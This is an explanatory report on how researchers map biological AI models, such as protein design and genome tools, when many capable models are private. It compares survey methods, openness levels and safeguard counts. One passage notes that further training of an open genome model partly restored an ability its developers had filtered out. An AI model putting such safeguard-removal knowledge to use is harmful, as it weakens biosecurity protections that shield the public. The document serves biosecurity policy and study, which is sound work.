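# Mapping biological AI models when the most capable tools may be private

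## What biological AI models are and how much of them outsiders can see

Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as protein sequences or DNA, or predict or design biological molecules, genomes or organisms. Drug companies use them to look for medicines, and university laboratories use them to study how proteins work, how mutations cause disease and how viruses change. Some of the same abilities could help a person make a dangerous virus or toxin, so researchers and governments have begun to compile systematic surveys of which models exist and what they can do. These surveys rely on published papers, public code and company documents, and they mostly miss the models that drug and biotechnology firms build and keep for their own use.

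The field has not settled on a name for these models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the AI industry's safety consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, uses "biological tools" to cover biological AI models, biological design tools and biological foundation models. Definitions also differ on borderline cases. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written by Carter and Butchello for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, requires that a tool learn from biological data and provide predictions, insights or designs about biology. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, also includes any model that can meaningfully manipulate large amounts of biological data, whatever its training, so its definition can cover a general chatbot.

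### What goes in and what comes out

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and what a protein does depends largely on the shape its chain folds into. Structure prediction models take the amino acid sequence, written as a string of letters, and predict the three-dimensional shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known example. ESMFold also predicts structure, using a protein language model, which learns statistical patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns them in text.

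Protein design works in the opposite direction. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, the user specifies a site on a target protein, and the model proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into a new protein that binds there (*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*). Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo is a model of this kind. Its proteins bound seven targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). However, many computer-made designs fail in the laboratory, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so somebody still has to make and test them.

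Genome models work on DNA. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome estimates the effects of changes in a DNA sequence. The Next Web's *Google’s map of every possible DNA typo* (2026) reports that the company has published a score for each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Other genome models, such as the Arc Institute's Evo 2, can also generate long new sequences. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. Researchers used it and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the resulting phages were viable.

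Predicting a pathogen's properties is a smaller field, and the one biosecurity researchers watch most closely. A model might take the sequence of a virus and estimate how easily the virus spreads or how well it resists a drug. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict which variants would thrive or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. A forecast that helps a vaccine maker prepare for a variant could also help someone trying to make that variant. But Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a periodic review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found that biological foundation models, the large multi-purpose ones, still generalise poorly, particularly to the effects of viral mutations.

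### Chatbots, and agents that run the models

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished general chatbots from biological design tools, and much of the later literature does the same. Chatbots learn mainly from human language and answer in it. They make existing knowledge easier to access, so they could help many people who lack expertise. Biological design tools raise the limit of what is possible, which matters most for states and other skilled, well-funded groups. Sandbrink sorted models by what they learn from and produce, so a language model that reads and writes genetic sequences counts as a design tool even if its architecture resembles a chatbot's.

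An agent is a general model with planning, memory and the ability to operate other software. Many biological models still require the user to work from a command line, prepare input files and interpret technical output. An agent can do much of this for the user, so people can use models they could not have run themselves.

By 2026 the boundary between biological and general AI models was less clear than it had been in 2023. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that in August the AI company Anthropic announced that its general model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets. Whether to include such a system in a survey of biological models is a matter of convention, but the choice affects the survey's results. Epoch AI includes the leading chatbots in its database of 1,196 models and finds that 3.2% of all entries have any documented safeguard,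 meaning a concrete measure against misuse such as filtered training data or restricted access. The figure is 95% among the leading chatbots and 1.4% among the other models.

### Why anyone surveys them

The immediate purpose of mapping is to find misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning those that would help a person cause biological harm. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for such capabilities. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up.

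Of the 13 tools that the assessment classed as potentially dangerous, eight (61.5%) were fully open source. Chan and colleagues add that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. This suggests that developers were not generally holding back the more worrying tools, at least among those the surveyors could find.

The remaining use of a list is to decide which models need safeguards and closer tests. Pannu and colleagues want developers to test models before release, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because testing for every conceivable harm would take too much effort. A list helps to pick which models to test. It is a poor substitute for the tests themselves, as the essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues: a list can record that a model exists, how large it is, whether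 its weights are available and any safeguards its developer reports, but few published studies directly measure models' security-relevant abilities.

### Degrees of visibility

How thoroughly outsiders can test a model depends on which parts its developer releases. Carter and Butchello divide a model into code, training data and weights. The code sets out the model's design and training procedure. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has both the weights and the code has the working model. A closed model is one whose weights are not public, whether or not outsiders can use it as a service. An in-house model is a closed model that only the firm that built or commissioned it can use.

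**Open weights** give outsiders the most complete view of a model. Boltz-2, developed by scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts protein structures and how strongly a potential drug will bind. Anyone with suitable computers can run it, alter it and test it on questions its developers never considered. Outsiders can also test whether a safeguard works. Researchers showed that further training of one open genome model partly restored an ability that its developers had tried to exclude by filtering the data. The weights do not reveal who is using copies of the model, or what data it was trained on unless the developer publishes that too. The developer also cannot recall the copies.

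The next category is **code or a web service without weights**, and its two forms allow different checks. AlphaMissense estimates whether a change of one amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. Google DeepMind (2023) published the code and the finished predictions but not the weights, and the code page, as mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, warns that the code is for reference and not for making new predictions. Outsiders can study the method and compare the published predictions with patient data, but they cannot run the model on new cases. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through a programming interface, which lets users send inputs and receive outputs while the model stays on the company's servers. It also released a smaller version with open weights. A tester can try any input the service accepts, but if the service returns nothing useful, the tester may not be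 able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the output. The company can also change the model between tests.

Under **managed access**, the developer keeps the weights and lets only people it has vetted use the model, often in tiers. AlphaProteo is open only to selected researchers, and OpenAI offers its life-science model GPT-Rosalind through a trusted access programme. According to the drug-design start-up Chai Discovery, the drug company Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform gives biotechnology companies the use of models trained on years of Lilly's research data. Carter and Butchello propose a scheme in which anyone may download a very low-risk model, while the full version of a high-risk model goes only to identifiable users with a specific project that needs it. Approved users can run real tests within the developer's terms, but everyone else depends on what those users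 publish. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-resourced institutions, so a small biosecurity group may fail the vetting.

**When a developer publishes a paper without releasing the model**, outsiders have only the developer's own account of it. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, issued a 27-page technical report on its drug design engine that gave little idea of how to reproduce the results, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. If such a report names its test sets, readers can run an open model on them and compare scores, but they have to take the firm's own score on trust. They also can't examine abilities that the firm did not choose to report. A drug company has good reason to publish how well its model predicts the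 binding of a medicine, but much less reason to publish what a biosecurity assessor would want to know.

Outsiders learn even less from **an announcement without a method**. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the drug company Pfizer licensed Chai-3, a model that Chai Discovery had not previously disclosed, along with a custom model trained on Pfizer's own data. Chai Discovery has also announced that it will train a model on Lilly's data for Lilly's exclusive use. Such announcements show that a model exists or soon will, who will use it, and roughly what for. According to the Pfizer announcement, Chai-3 fails at antibody design half as often as the previous version, but nobody without access to the model can test that claim.

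The final category is models with **no public trace**. A firm may train a model on its own measurements, use it to choose which molecules to make, and never mention it publicly. Outsiders cannot check anything about such a model directly, and they do not know how many exist. Epoch AI acknowledges having "limited insight" into what biotechnology and drug companies develop in-house.

Published estimates disagree about how open even the known models are. Bengio and colleagues write that most biological AI tools are open-weight. In Epoch AI's count, which is newer and much larger than most, only about 23% of models have open weights, while 58% have public code for running the model and 46% have public training data. The two are hard to reconcile, though part of the gap may come from what people count as open. In the RAND assessment, for example, 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source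 component. The lack of open weights may also matter less to a capable user than these figures suggest. Carter and Butchello note that a competent team with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, and most of the models in Epoch AI's database are small by current standards.

A single developer can also have both public and private models. Boltz, the organisation that now develops Boltz-2, agreed to refine its latest models on Pfizer's historical data to create versions exclusive to the company, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Boltz and Pfizer Announce Strategic Collaboration*. A surveyor can list, run and correctly rate Boltz-2 without knowing how much better the Pfizer versions are at the same task.

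### Why firms keep models closed and academics publish

The most obvious reason for secrecy is money. A model that finds better drug candidates is worth more to a firm if its competitors lack it, and many drug companies treat their data and the tools they build from them as trade secrets. The data often cost more than the tools. The Pharma Letter's *Chai Discovery enters AI collaboration with Eli Lilly* values Lilly's proprietary data behind TuneLab's models at more than $1 billion. One developer interviewed by Carter and Butchello described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data. If that is right, a firm that releases a model's weights gives away some of the value of its data.

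Patents are another reason to delay publication, because disclosing an invention early can invalidate a later patent claim. One foundation that shares biological datasets holds new ones back for a period so that their creators can first publish or file provisional patent applications.

Safety is another reason to restrict access. Anthropic withholds protein design and some other biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model, and acknowledges that such abilities could help people develop bioweapons. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model was closed for safety or for profit. The developers and funders whom Carter and Butchello interviewed said that biosecurity is often one of many considerations, alongside commercial interests and licensing terms.

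Academic groups face nearly opposite incentives. Biologists expect one another to share their methods so that others can review, repeat and extend the work, and most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools. Restricting access also costs money, because somebody has to host the model, draft the licences and check each applicant. A university laboratory with high staff turnover may have nobody to do this. There are exceptions, such as the tiered access that Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation set up for the riskier data and tools after a study in *Science* on the screening of DNA orders. But several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back.

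These incentives shape the public record that surveys rely on. Epoch AI finds that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models, while companies are far more prominent among the 72 it classes as notable. Company secrecy also varies. In 2023, Sandbrink named influential open-source protein models from Salesforce, Meta and Google DeepMind.

Researchers disagree about what the missing models mean for policy. One view is that a careful record of public models gives governments enough information to decide where safeguards and tests should go, which fits RAND's plan for a continuously updated observatory. A second view, which draws on Teran, is that the strongest models are becoming less visible to outsiders as private data become the main source of improvement, so surveys will increasingly miss the most advanced capabilities. A third is that closed models are less dangerous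 than open ones. RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that access to company tools and data is already restricted and that open models are more concerning.

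## How a survey of the public record is made

How well each of these views holds up depends on what the surveys miss, which depends on how people compile them. Epoch AI published its survey in February 2026 for Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that works to reduce pandemic risks. It covers models that appeared from about September 2024 onwards. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described an earlier Epoch AI dataset of more than 360 models. The new one lists 1,196, and Epoch AI used language models for most of the reading.

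Epoch AI searched databases of research papers, filtered the results with language models, and extracted facts about each biological model from the remaining papers. A researcher then reviewed the most important entries. Nearly everything in Epoch AI's database therefore comes from a paper.

### Searching for papers

Epoch AI took its categories, with some changes, from the Global Risk Index, the survey by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that led to the assessment of 57 tools. The nine categories are:

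- protein engineering
- design of small molecules, which include most conventional drugs
- design of viral vectors, the altered viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells in gene therapy
- genetic modification and genome design
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- prediction of pathogens' properties and of their interactions with hosts
- general-purpose biological models
- research agents, which operate other biological tools
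- desk research agents, which review literature and help with planning

The database classifies the leading chatbots as general-purpose models or desk research agents. The definitions of the other categories favour models that help to design something. A protein model that only interprets laboratory measurements is excluded, while a model that predicts the effects of mutations counts as a genetic tool if people use it to guide editing.

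Epoch AI then searched three collections of papers. In Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research, its queries paired biological phrases with computing phrases. A paper on proteins had to match both a phrase such as "protein design" or "protein folding" and one such as "deep learning" or "neural network". In OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, Epoch AI searched by keyword and by concept, a subject label that OpenAlex attaches to papers. A concept search can find a paper that uses none of the expected phrases. The third collection was ChemRxiv, where chemists post papers before peer review. Together the searches produced roughly 34,000 candidates.

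The wording of the queries affects which models the search finds. The published Semantic Scholar queries include no set for general-purpose biological models, and neither "foundation model" nor "protein language model" appears in them. A paper about a large DNA model would have to match one of the other sets or turn up through OpenAlex. All the terms are in English, although China is one of the two countries that produce the most models. Epoch AI partly addressed this problem by manually adding the notable models it already knew about, so the automated search is mainly for finding less prominent ones.

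Collaborators at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied the first version of the keywords, so the two surveys probably miss some of the same models. Overlap between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence that they are complete than it would be if the teams had searched independently.

### Screening the papers and extracting the facts

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, screened each candidate's title and abstract and labeled the paper yes, no or maybe. Epoch AI had given the model examples of papers to exclude. Epoch AI kept the maybes because it considered missing a relevant paper worse than checking another full text. A language model then applied similar criteria to the complete papers.

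Some papers dropped out between these two checks because Epoch AI would have had to buy each one individually. It downloaded most of the full texts automatically from large preprint servers, but could not get 643 papers this way. Staff downloaded 478 of them by hand and left out the remaining 165.

Those 165 papers had already passed the abstract check, so they were more likely to qualify for the database than a random paper from the 34,000. If each had described one new model, the database would have grown by about 14%. The true loss is probably smaller, since the full-text check would have rejected some. The loss may not be random, because subscription journals and preprint servers probably attract different fields and kinds of author. Epoch AI gives no breakdown of the papers it left out.

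Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, then extracted each biological model's name, category, size, training data, safeguards and terms of access. For nearly every field, it had to supply short verbatim quotations from the paper or leave the field empty if it found none. It could enter a model's size or mark the model as unreleased only if the authors stated that information.

The quotations make entries easy to check, but they show only what a paper states. If a paper states that the weights have been released, the entry will show open weights whether or not the download works. An entry can also miss weights that are available, because a paper that mentions only code on GitHub should get no open-weights label, even if the weights are in the same folder. Such omissions may explain part of the gap between Epoch AI's low count of open-weight models and the statement by Bengio and colleagues that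 most biological tools are open-weight.

If a paper presents small and large versions of a model as official variants, Epoch AI gives each version its own entry. It lists a model without a name as "Unnamed model". Some of the 1,196 entries are therefore closely related, and 253 are models that somebody made by further training an existing one. For more than a quarter of the entries, Epoch AI has no information about the organisation behind the model, so the database cannot show whether a firm or a university built it.

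### Which models a person checks, and what counts as a safeguard

For 1,124 of the entries, language models alone did the annotation, apart from a human check of any reported safeguards. A researcher reviewed the other 72, which Epoch AI calls notable, and verified or corrected every field. A model counts as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- a person or group noteworthy in biology, AI or a related field created it
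- its GitHub repository has more than 1,000 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark
- its paper has more than 100 citations
- its paper appeared in *Nature* or *Science*
- Epoch AI considers it notable for some other reason

Epoch AI's instructions to Gemini were broader than this. Epoch AI accepted fifteen journals, including *PNAS*, *eLife* and *Nature Communications*, and counted an affiliation with any of about twenty institutions, such as Harvard and MIT, as a sign of a notable creator. Since only 72 models received the label, Epoch AI presumably used these flags as a first filter. The list of institutions includes several AI companies and two protein-design start-ups, but no large drug company. Stars and citations also increase with public use, so even a good model will tend to have few of either if outsiders cannot download it.

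Epoch AI applies its definition of a safeguard strictly. It asked Gemini to look for four kinds of measure: removing hazardous material from the training data for safety reasons, testing for dangerous abilities before release, carrying out a formal risk assessment before release, and adding a technical measure after training, such as a filter on the model's outputs. Ordinary data cleaning, tests of the model's accuracy, and statements that the benefits of release outweigh the risks do not count. A model can therefore be recorded as "None described" even if its developers discuss misuse at length.

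A person checked every entry with a reported safeguard, which should remove most safeguards reported by mistake. Epoch AI describes no such check of the much larger group without one, except for the notable models, so it could have missed some safeguards. Epoch AI's report counts limits on who may use a model as a safeguard, but the four kinds in the instructions do not include such limits. A developer whose only precaution is to vet its users could therefore be recorded as having no safeguard. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because Epoch AI leaves the safeguard data out of the public version and shares it on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

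### How many relevant papers the screening misses

Two measures describe the quality of a search or a screening step:

Recall = relevant papers kept ÷ all relevant papers

Precision = relevant papers kept ÷ all papers kept

Medical researchers usually call recall "sensitivity". They also report specificity, the share of irrelevant papers that the screener rejects. When relevant papers are rare, a screener can have high recall and high specificity and still have low precision. Suppose 1,200 of the 34,000 candidates are relevant, and a language model has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It keeps 1,140 relevant papers and rejects 60. It also keeps 3,280 of the 32,800 irrelevant ones, so only about 26% of the papers it keeps are relevant. A second check on the full texts can remove the irrelevant papers, but it can't recover the 60 relevant ones because it covers only the papers the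 model kept.

That is why people who use these tools usually prioritise recall. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test of language models on reviews in software engineering, targets at least 95% recall with around 50% precision. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes small models that reached perfect recall on the reviews it examined but let in many irrelevant papers, partly because the researchers had written the prompts to favour recall. Epoch AI's decision to keep the maybes also favours recall.

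*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports a trial of six models on the searches behind 23 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Across 119,695 records, the best combinations of model and prompt found between 76% and 100% of the relevant records, but fewer than 10% of the records they selected were relevant. On a smaller set of 800 records, the best human result was 78% of the relevant records, while the best language model found them all.

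Newer models do not always have higher recall. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reviews many studies, including one in which GPT-3.5 found 90% of the relevant papers and GPT-4 found 81%. GPT-4 was much better at rejecting irrelevant papers, with a specificity of 99.6%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-3.5. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* shows a similar trade-off among models of about the same age. GPT-4o had a recall of 85% and a specificity of 97%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 94% and 80%. The samples were small, and the plausible range for GPT-4o's recall was 67% to 94%.

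Epoch AI relied on prompts, which may be part of the problem. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that results from screening with language models have been inconsistent because a prompt alone may give a model too little context. They trained a small model on one review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts, and its combined score for precision and recall was 81% higher than the untrained version's.

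These tests did not measure Epoch AI's own screening, and Epoch AI reports no recall figure for it. Most of them used older models and medical questions. Epoch AI's question may be easier, because authors who have built a new model usually announce it in the abstract. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, tested GPT-5 and other recent models on both abstracts and full texts, but their abstract test covered a single medical review with 165 articles, so it provides little evidence about a search of this size.

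Epoch AI could estimate its recall by having people read a random sample of the rejected papers, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers read 300 rejected papers and found none relevant, then by a standard statistical rule, up to about 1% of all rejected papers could still be relevant. If there were 30,000 rejected papers, that would be as many as 300 missed papers.

Losses at different stages also compound. If the search, the abstract check, the full-text check and the extraction each kept 95% of what they should, the survey would include about 81% of the relevant models that have papers. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) skipped the keyword search and had a language model assess records in a medical database directly. This could help find papers that use unexpected words, but it would still miss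 models that nobody has written about.

### Asking experts as well as searching the literature

The tools in the Global Risk Index came from three sources. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides for a January webinar, lists 890 tools from a literature search, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from targeted searches. These add up to 1,131, the number of unique tools given in the slides, so the figures for experts and targeted searches presumably exclude tools that were already on the list. If so, the literature search alone would have missed about a fifth of the tools.

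The team shortlisted 367 of the 1,131 tools that might have leading capabilities, then chose 57 for close assessment. It picked the 57 for a mixture of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities rather than at random, so percentages based on them do not carry over to the full list. The Index sorts tools into eight categories. Unlike Epoch AI, it separates tools that predict pathogens' properties from tools that predict how pathogens interact with hosts. It also has a category for designing, simulating and automating experiments.

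Chan and colleagues give a total of 1,107 tools, while the slides show 1,131, both across 76 countries. Neither source explains the difference of 24, or about 2%, and both give the same number of finalists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had announced the Index by October 2025, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, a newsletter about biological risks (Tessa and Anemone, 2025). The team may have revised its list between then and the webinar, but that is a guess.

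Experts suggest tools they have used or heard about, so their suggestions probably favour well-known laboratories and their own specialities. An expert at a drug company may know of an in-house model but be bound by confidentiality not to mention it. Outsiders cannot check which tools made the final 57, because the Index does not name them. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret the omission as a deliberate precaution against giving ideas to people who might misuse the tools.

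### Code repositories and company documents

Developers often publish their code on GitHub and their weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Searching these sites can reveal models whose developers never wrote a paper. A surveyor can also check whether the weights are available, what the licence allows and when the developers last changed the code. Epoch AI used GitHub stars to help decide which models were notable, but it searched for models only in three collections of papers. RAND plans to use automated web searches to find new tools for its observatory, the successor to the Index. A specialised language model would sort the tools by their technical descriptions, and experts would review the results.

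Anyone can upload a copy of an open model, convert it to another file format or train it a little further and give it a new name. Counting every upload would overstate how many different models exist, but excluding all derived models would miss versions with new abilities. Epoch AI includes a derived model if a paper describes substantial further training, and it records the original. These records show how much of the field depends on a few systems. For example, 58 entries build on ESM-2, a family of protein language models whose different sizes Epoch AI treats as one model for this count.

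Different versions of the same model cause similar problems. In a paper written at a hackathon, Manlangit and colleagues compared two Epoch AI databases. One listed RFdiffusion2, RFdiffusion3 and another version of the protein design tool RFdiffusion. The other, a general database of AI models, listed only the original. They concluded that broad registries undercount specialised protein tools. That seems right for RFdiffusion, but one family of models is weak evidence for the general claim.

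Their paper also shows how easily a gap in a list can mislead. They note that ProteinMPNN, an influential protein design model, is missing from Epoch AI's data. The new survey omits it too, but that isn't evidence about the quality of the search, because ProteinMPNN came out in 2022 and the survey starts in September 2024. Categories can mislead as well. Epoch AI files ESM3 under general-purpose models, so anyone who counts only the protein engineering entries will miss one of the best-known protein models.

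Company documents such as technical reports, product pages and model cards add details that papers often lack. A model card is a short summary of what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it falls short. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) is a hand-compiled collection of roughly 10 to 20 examples, drawn from developers' public statements and journal articles. According to its entry for AlphaFold 3, the model runs on a secure server that is free to use but requires a login, and its developers consulted experts and evaluated the model for possible misuse. Google DeepMind reported engaging with more than 50 specialists.

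When a developer has published little, the collection uses the value "Not reported". Google's AI co-scientist, a research agent, has this label for both cost and user interaction because Google had released it only to a small group of testers. But Epoch AI names it as one of the few systems outside the leading chatbots whose developers followed similar practices in assessing risks and testing before release. A company can therefore be fairly open about its safety procedures while outsiders remain unsure how people use its product.

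The two projects also count different things. Shiying. H and ptnhean record a statement acknowledging the risk of misuse as a biosecurity action, but Epoch AI does not accept such a statement as a safeguard. If a developer published one paragraph about the dangers of its model and did nothing else, the model would have an entry under biosecurity actions in Shiying. H and ptnhean's collection and "None described" in Epoch AI's.

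A more serious weakness is that outsiders often cannot test the claims in company documents, and a product page can change without notice. When Epoch AI records that a developer filtered its training data, it does not assess whether the filter works. Academic papers call for the same caution, but other researchers can usually check an open academic model. A surveyor can at least record who made each claim, when, and whether anyone else has tested it.

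### An open model and an in-house model, stage by stage

Suppose a university group trains a model to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, then posts a preprint and releases the code and weights. A drug company trains the model further on twenty years of its own unpublished measurements. Its chemists use the new version every week, and the company publishes nothing about it. Boltz and Pfizer have a real agreement of roughly this kind, except that they announced it.

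| Stage | The university model | What the company's version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The preprint mentions protein design and deep learning, so it matches a query | A paper in a searchable collection, or a surveyor who already knows about the model |
| Abstract check | The abstract announces a new model, and GPT-5-mini answers yes | An abstract about the model, and not just about a drug it helped to find |
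| Full text | Epoch AI downloads the preprint automatically | A paper that Epoch AI can get without buying it |
| Extraction | Gemini finds quotations for the name, training data and open weights | Published details that Gemini can quote |
| Human review | The model qualifies if its repository passes 1,000 stars or its paper passes 100 citations | A well-known developer, a prominent paper or a decision by Epoch AI |

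The survey misses the company's version at the first stage because it has no public paper, and better screening would not change that. If half of all relevant models had no public paper, even a perfect literature search would have a recall of only 50%.

The company might later publish a paper about a promising drug and mention in the methods section that an in-house model suggested the molecule. A keyword search could find that paper, but GPT-5-mini would probably reject it based on the abstract, because Epoch AI wants papers that describe the training of a model and this one describes a drug. The filter would be working as intended, but the survey would lose one of the few public signs that the model exists.

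If the company instead published a technical report on the model but kept the weights private, the model could appear in Epoch AI's database, which has an "Unreleased" label for models that developers describe in a publication but do not make available. The entry may be complete if the report is detailed. If the company issued only a press release, the Global Risk Index's experts or targeted searches might pick up the model's name, and Epoch AI could add it by hand, but most of the fields would stay empty.

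In the database, the university model's entry would list the public models that other groups had built from it, but not the company's version. Nothing in the entry would indicate that a model was missing. Epoch AI acknowledges this gap, saying it has "limited insight" into in-house models.

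## The view that the public record is enough to guide policy

A government can act sensibly on a list of models it knows is incomplete. If published papers already describe models with worrying abilities, officials can choose which to test first and fund work on safeguards without waiting to learn what drug companies keep in-house. Researchers who recommend regular assessments based on papers and expert opinion take roughly this position. In 2024 they also doubted that governments had a practical alternative, because testing biological AI models directly looked expensive and possibly dangerous.

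### The 2024 case against starting with tests

*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written by Smith, Rose and colleagues for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advised the government to start with a structured review of the scientific and professional literature, combined with expert advice and repeated regularly. This was simpler than testing biological models before release, which seemed a natural next step for Britain's AI Safety Institute. By 2024 the leading AI companies had agreed to let the institute test their chatbots in this way.

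The same team gave its reasons in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, and one was the variety of the models. Testers can put much the same questions to any chatbot, but biological models differ in their inputs and outputs. A test written for a protein design model would not work on a genome assembly tool. Different kinds of model also need testers with different expertise.

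Testing only the riskiest models would save work, but someone would first have to identify them. Only a few companies build the leading chatbots, and they use enormous computing power to do it, so a regulator can select models by either criterion. Neither works well in biology, where many universities and firms build leading models and some need little computing power to train.

A US presidential order of 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ computing operations. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

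Smith and colleagues added that nobody understood the threat well enough to rank the models. It was unclear which steps in making a biological weapon were hardest, and so which models would help an attacker most. The answer might also differ between a poorly funded group and a well-funded one.

The objection that has lasted best is that the tests themselves can be dangerous. Testers who try to get harmful information out of a chatbot are mostly checking whether it will tell a novice what experts already know. Halstead pointed out that a similar test of a biological model might have to show whether the model can produce something dangerous that nobody knew before. Somebody might then have to make it in a laboratory to find out whether the result was real. Even writing such a test can be hazardous, because whoever writes it has to work out how to do the task.

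This argument is very strong against the most extreme tests but much weaker against milder ones. A tester can check how well a model predicts properties that scientists have already measured and published. This takes skill and money, but it doesn't involve designing or making anything new, so it would not create a new pathogen. The 2024 case therefore supports caution about what to test more than it supports relying on papers alone.

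Halstead proposed that a government first list the capabilities that would be dangerous in a biological model and estimate how much risk each would create. It would then search the published literature from industry and universities for evidence that any released model has these capabilities. Depending on the findings, it could order closer tests, fund research on safeguards, issue voluntary guidance or write new rules. Halstead thought governments might eventually need to approve especially risky models before publication.

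Smith and colleagues also allowed for testing when papers and expert opinion could not settle whether a high-risk group of models was dangerous. Specialists could probe those models directly, then use what they learned to build automated tests for later ones. A year later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, still suggested that governments might do better to begin with literature-based assessments and voluntary guidelines. By January 2026, the Global Risk Index had supplied a list of candidates for testing, and Zakaria was recommending urgent tests of the highest-priority tools.

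### How the Global Risk Index turns a list into ratings

The Index puts much of the 2024 advice into practice. The team narrowed its 1,131 tools to 57, recorded when and where each one had appeared, and mapped the tools to the stages of a biological attack at which they might help. It then assessed each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined these into a single score. The team used the score to judge how urgently somebody should act.

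| Rating | Advice | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

According to Manlangit and colleagues, protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, which limits what any one government could do about them alone.

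Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, but that share may be partly a result of the scoring method, which counts availability. If two tools have the same capabilities and only one is free to download, the free one presumably scores higher and is more likely to be rated red. The lack of correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility does not have this problem, because that comparison doesn't use the combined score.

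The samples are also small. If the developer of one red tool changed its licence, the 61.5% would change by nearly eight percentage points. With 57 tools, a standard test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three. The lack of a detected correlation is good evidence against a strong tendency to restrict access to riskier tools, but the test could easily have missed a weak one.

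These cautions matter because Bengio and colleagues repeat the figures in a report meant for policymakers around the world. They state that 23% of the top tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open. Both percentages are correct, but a reader might not guess that the second refers to eight tools.

### Openness and safeguards across the wider field

Epoch AI's survey covers far more models than the Index rated. It records what developers have released and what precautions they have reported, but it does not rate how dangerous the models are. Of the models surveyed, 58% have public code for running them, 28% have public training code, and 23% have open weights. Only 3.8%, about 45 models, are available solely through a programming interface, which lets the developer see and limit what people do with the model.

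Most developers in the survey have released at least some of what another team would need to run or rebuild their model, which matters to anyone who wants developers to control access. A rule that covered only models with open weights would miss many models whose code and data are public.

A handful of chatbots distort the best-known result, that only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguard. Epoch AI gives percentages rather than counts, but the only obvious counts that fit them are about 38 models with a safeguard, made up of 21 of the 22 leading chatbots in the database and 17 of the other 1,174 models. The chatbots make up less than 2% of the entries but more than double the overall rate. If Epoch AI added another 22 chatbots with the same share of safeguards, the overall rate would rise to nearly 5% even if no biology laboratory had changed what it does.

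The same pattern holds for other precautions. About 30 models have a documented risk assessment from before their release, but 18 of those are leading chatbots, which leaves roughly a dozen specialised models. About 28 models were tested for dangerous abilities, but 19 of those are chatbots, which leaves about nine specialised models.

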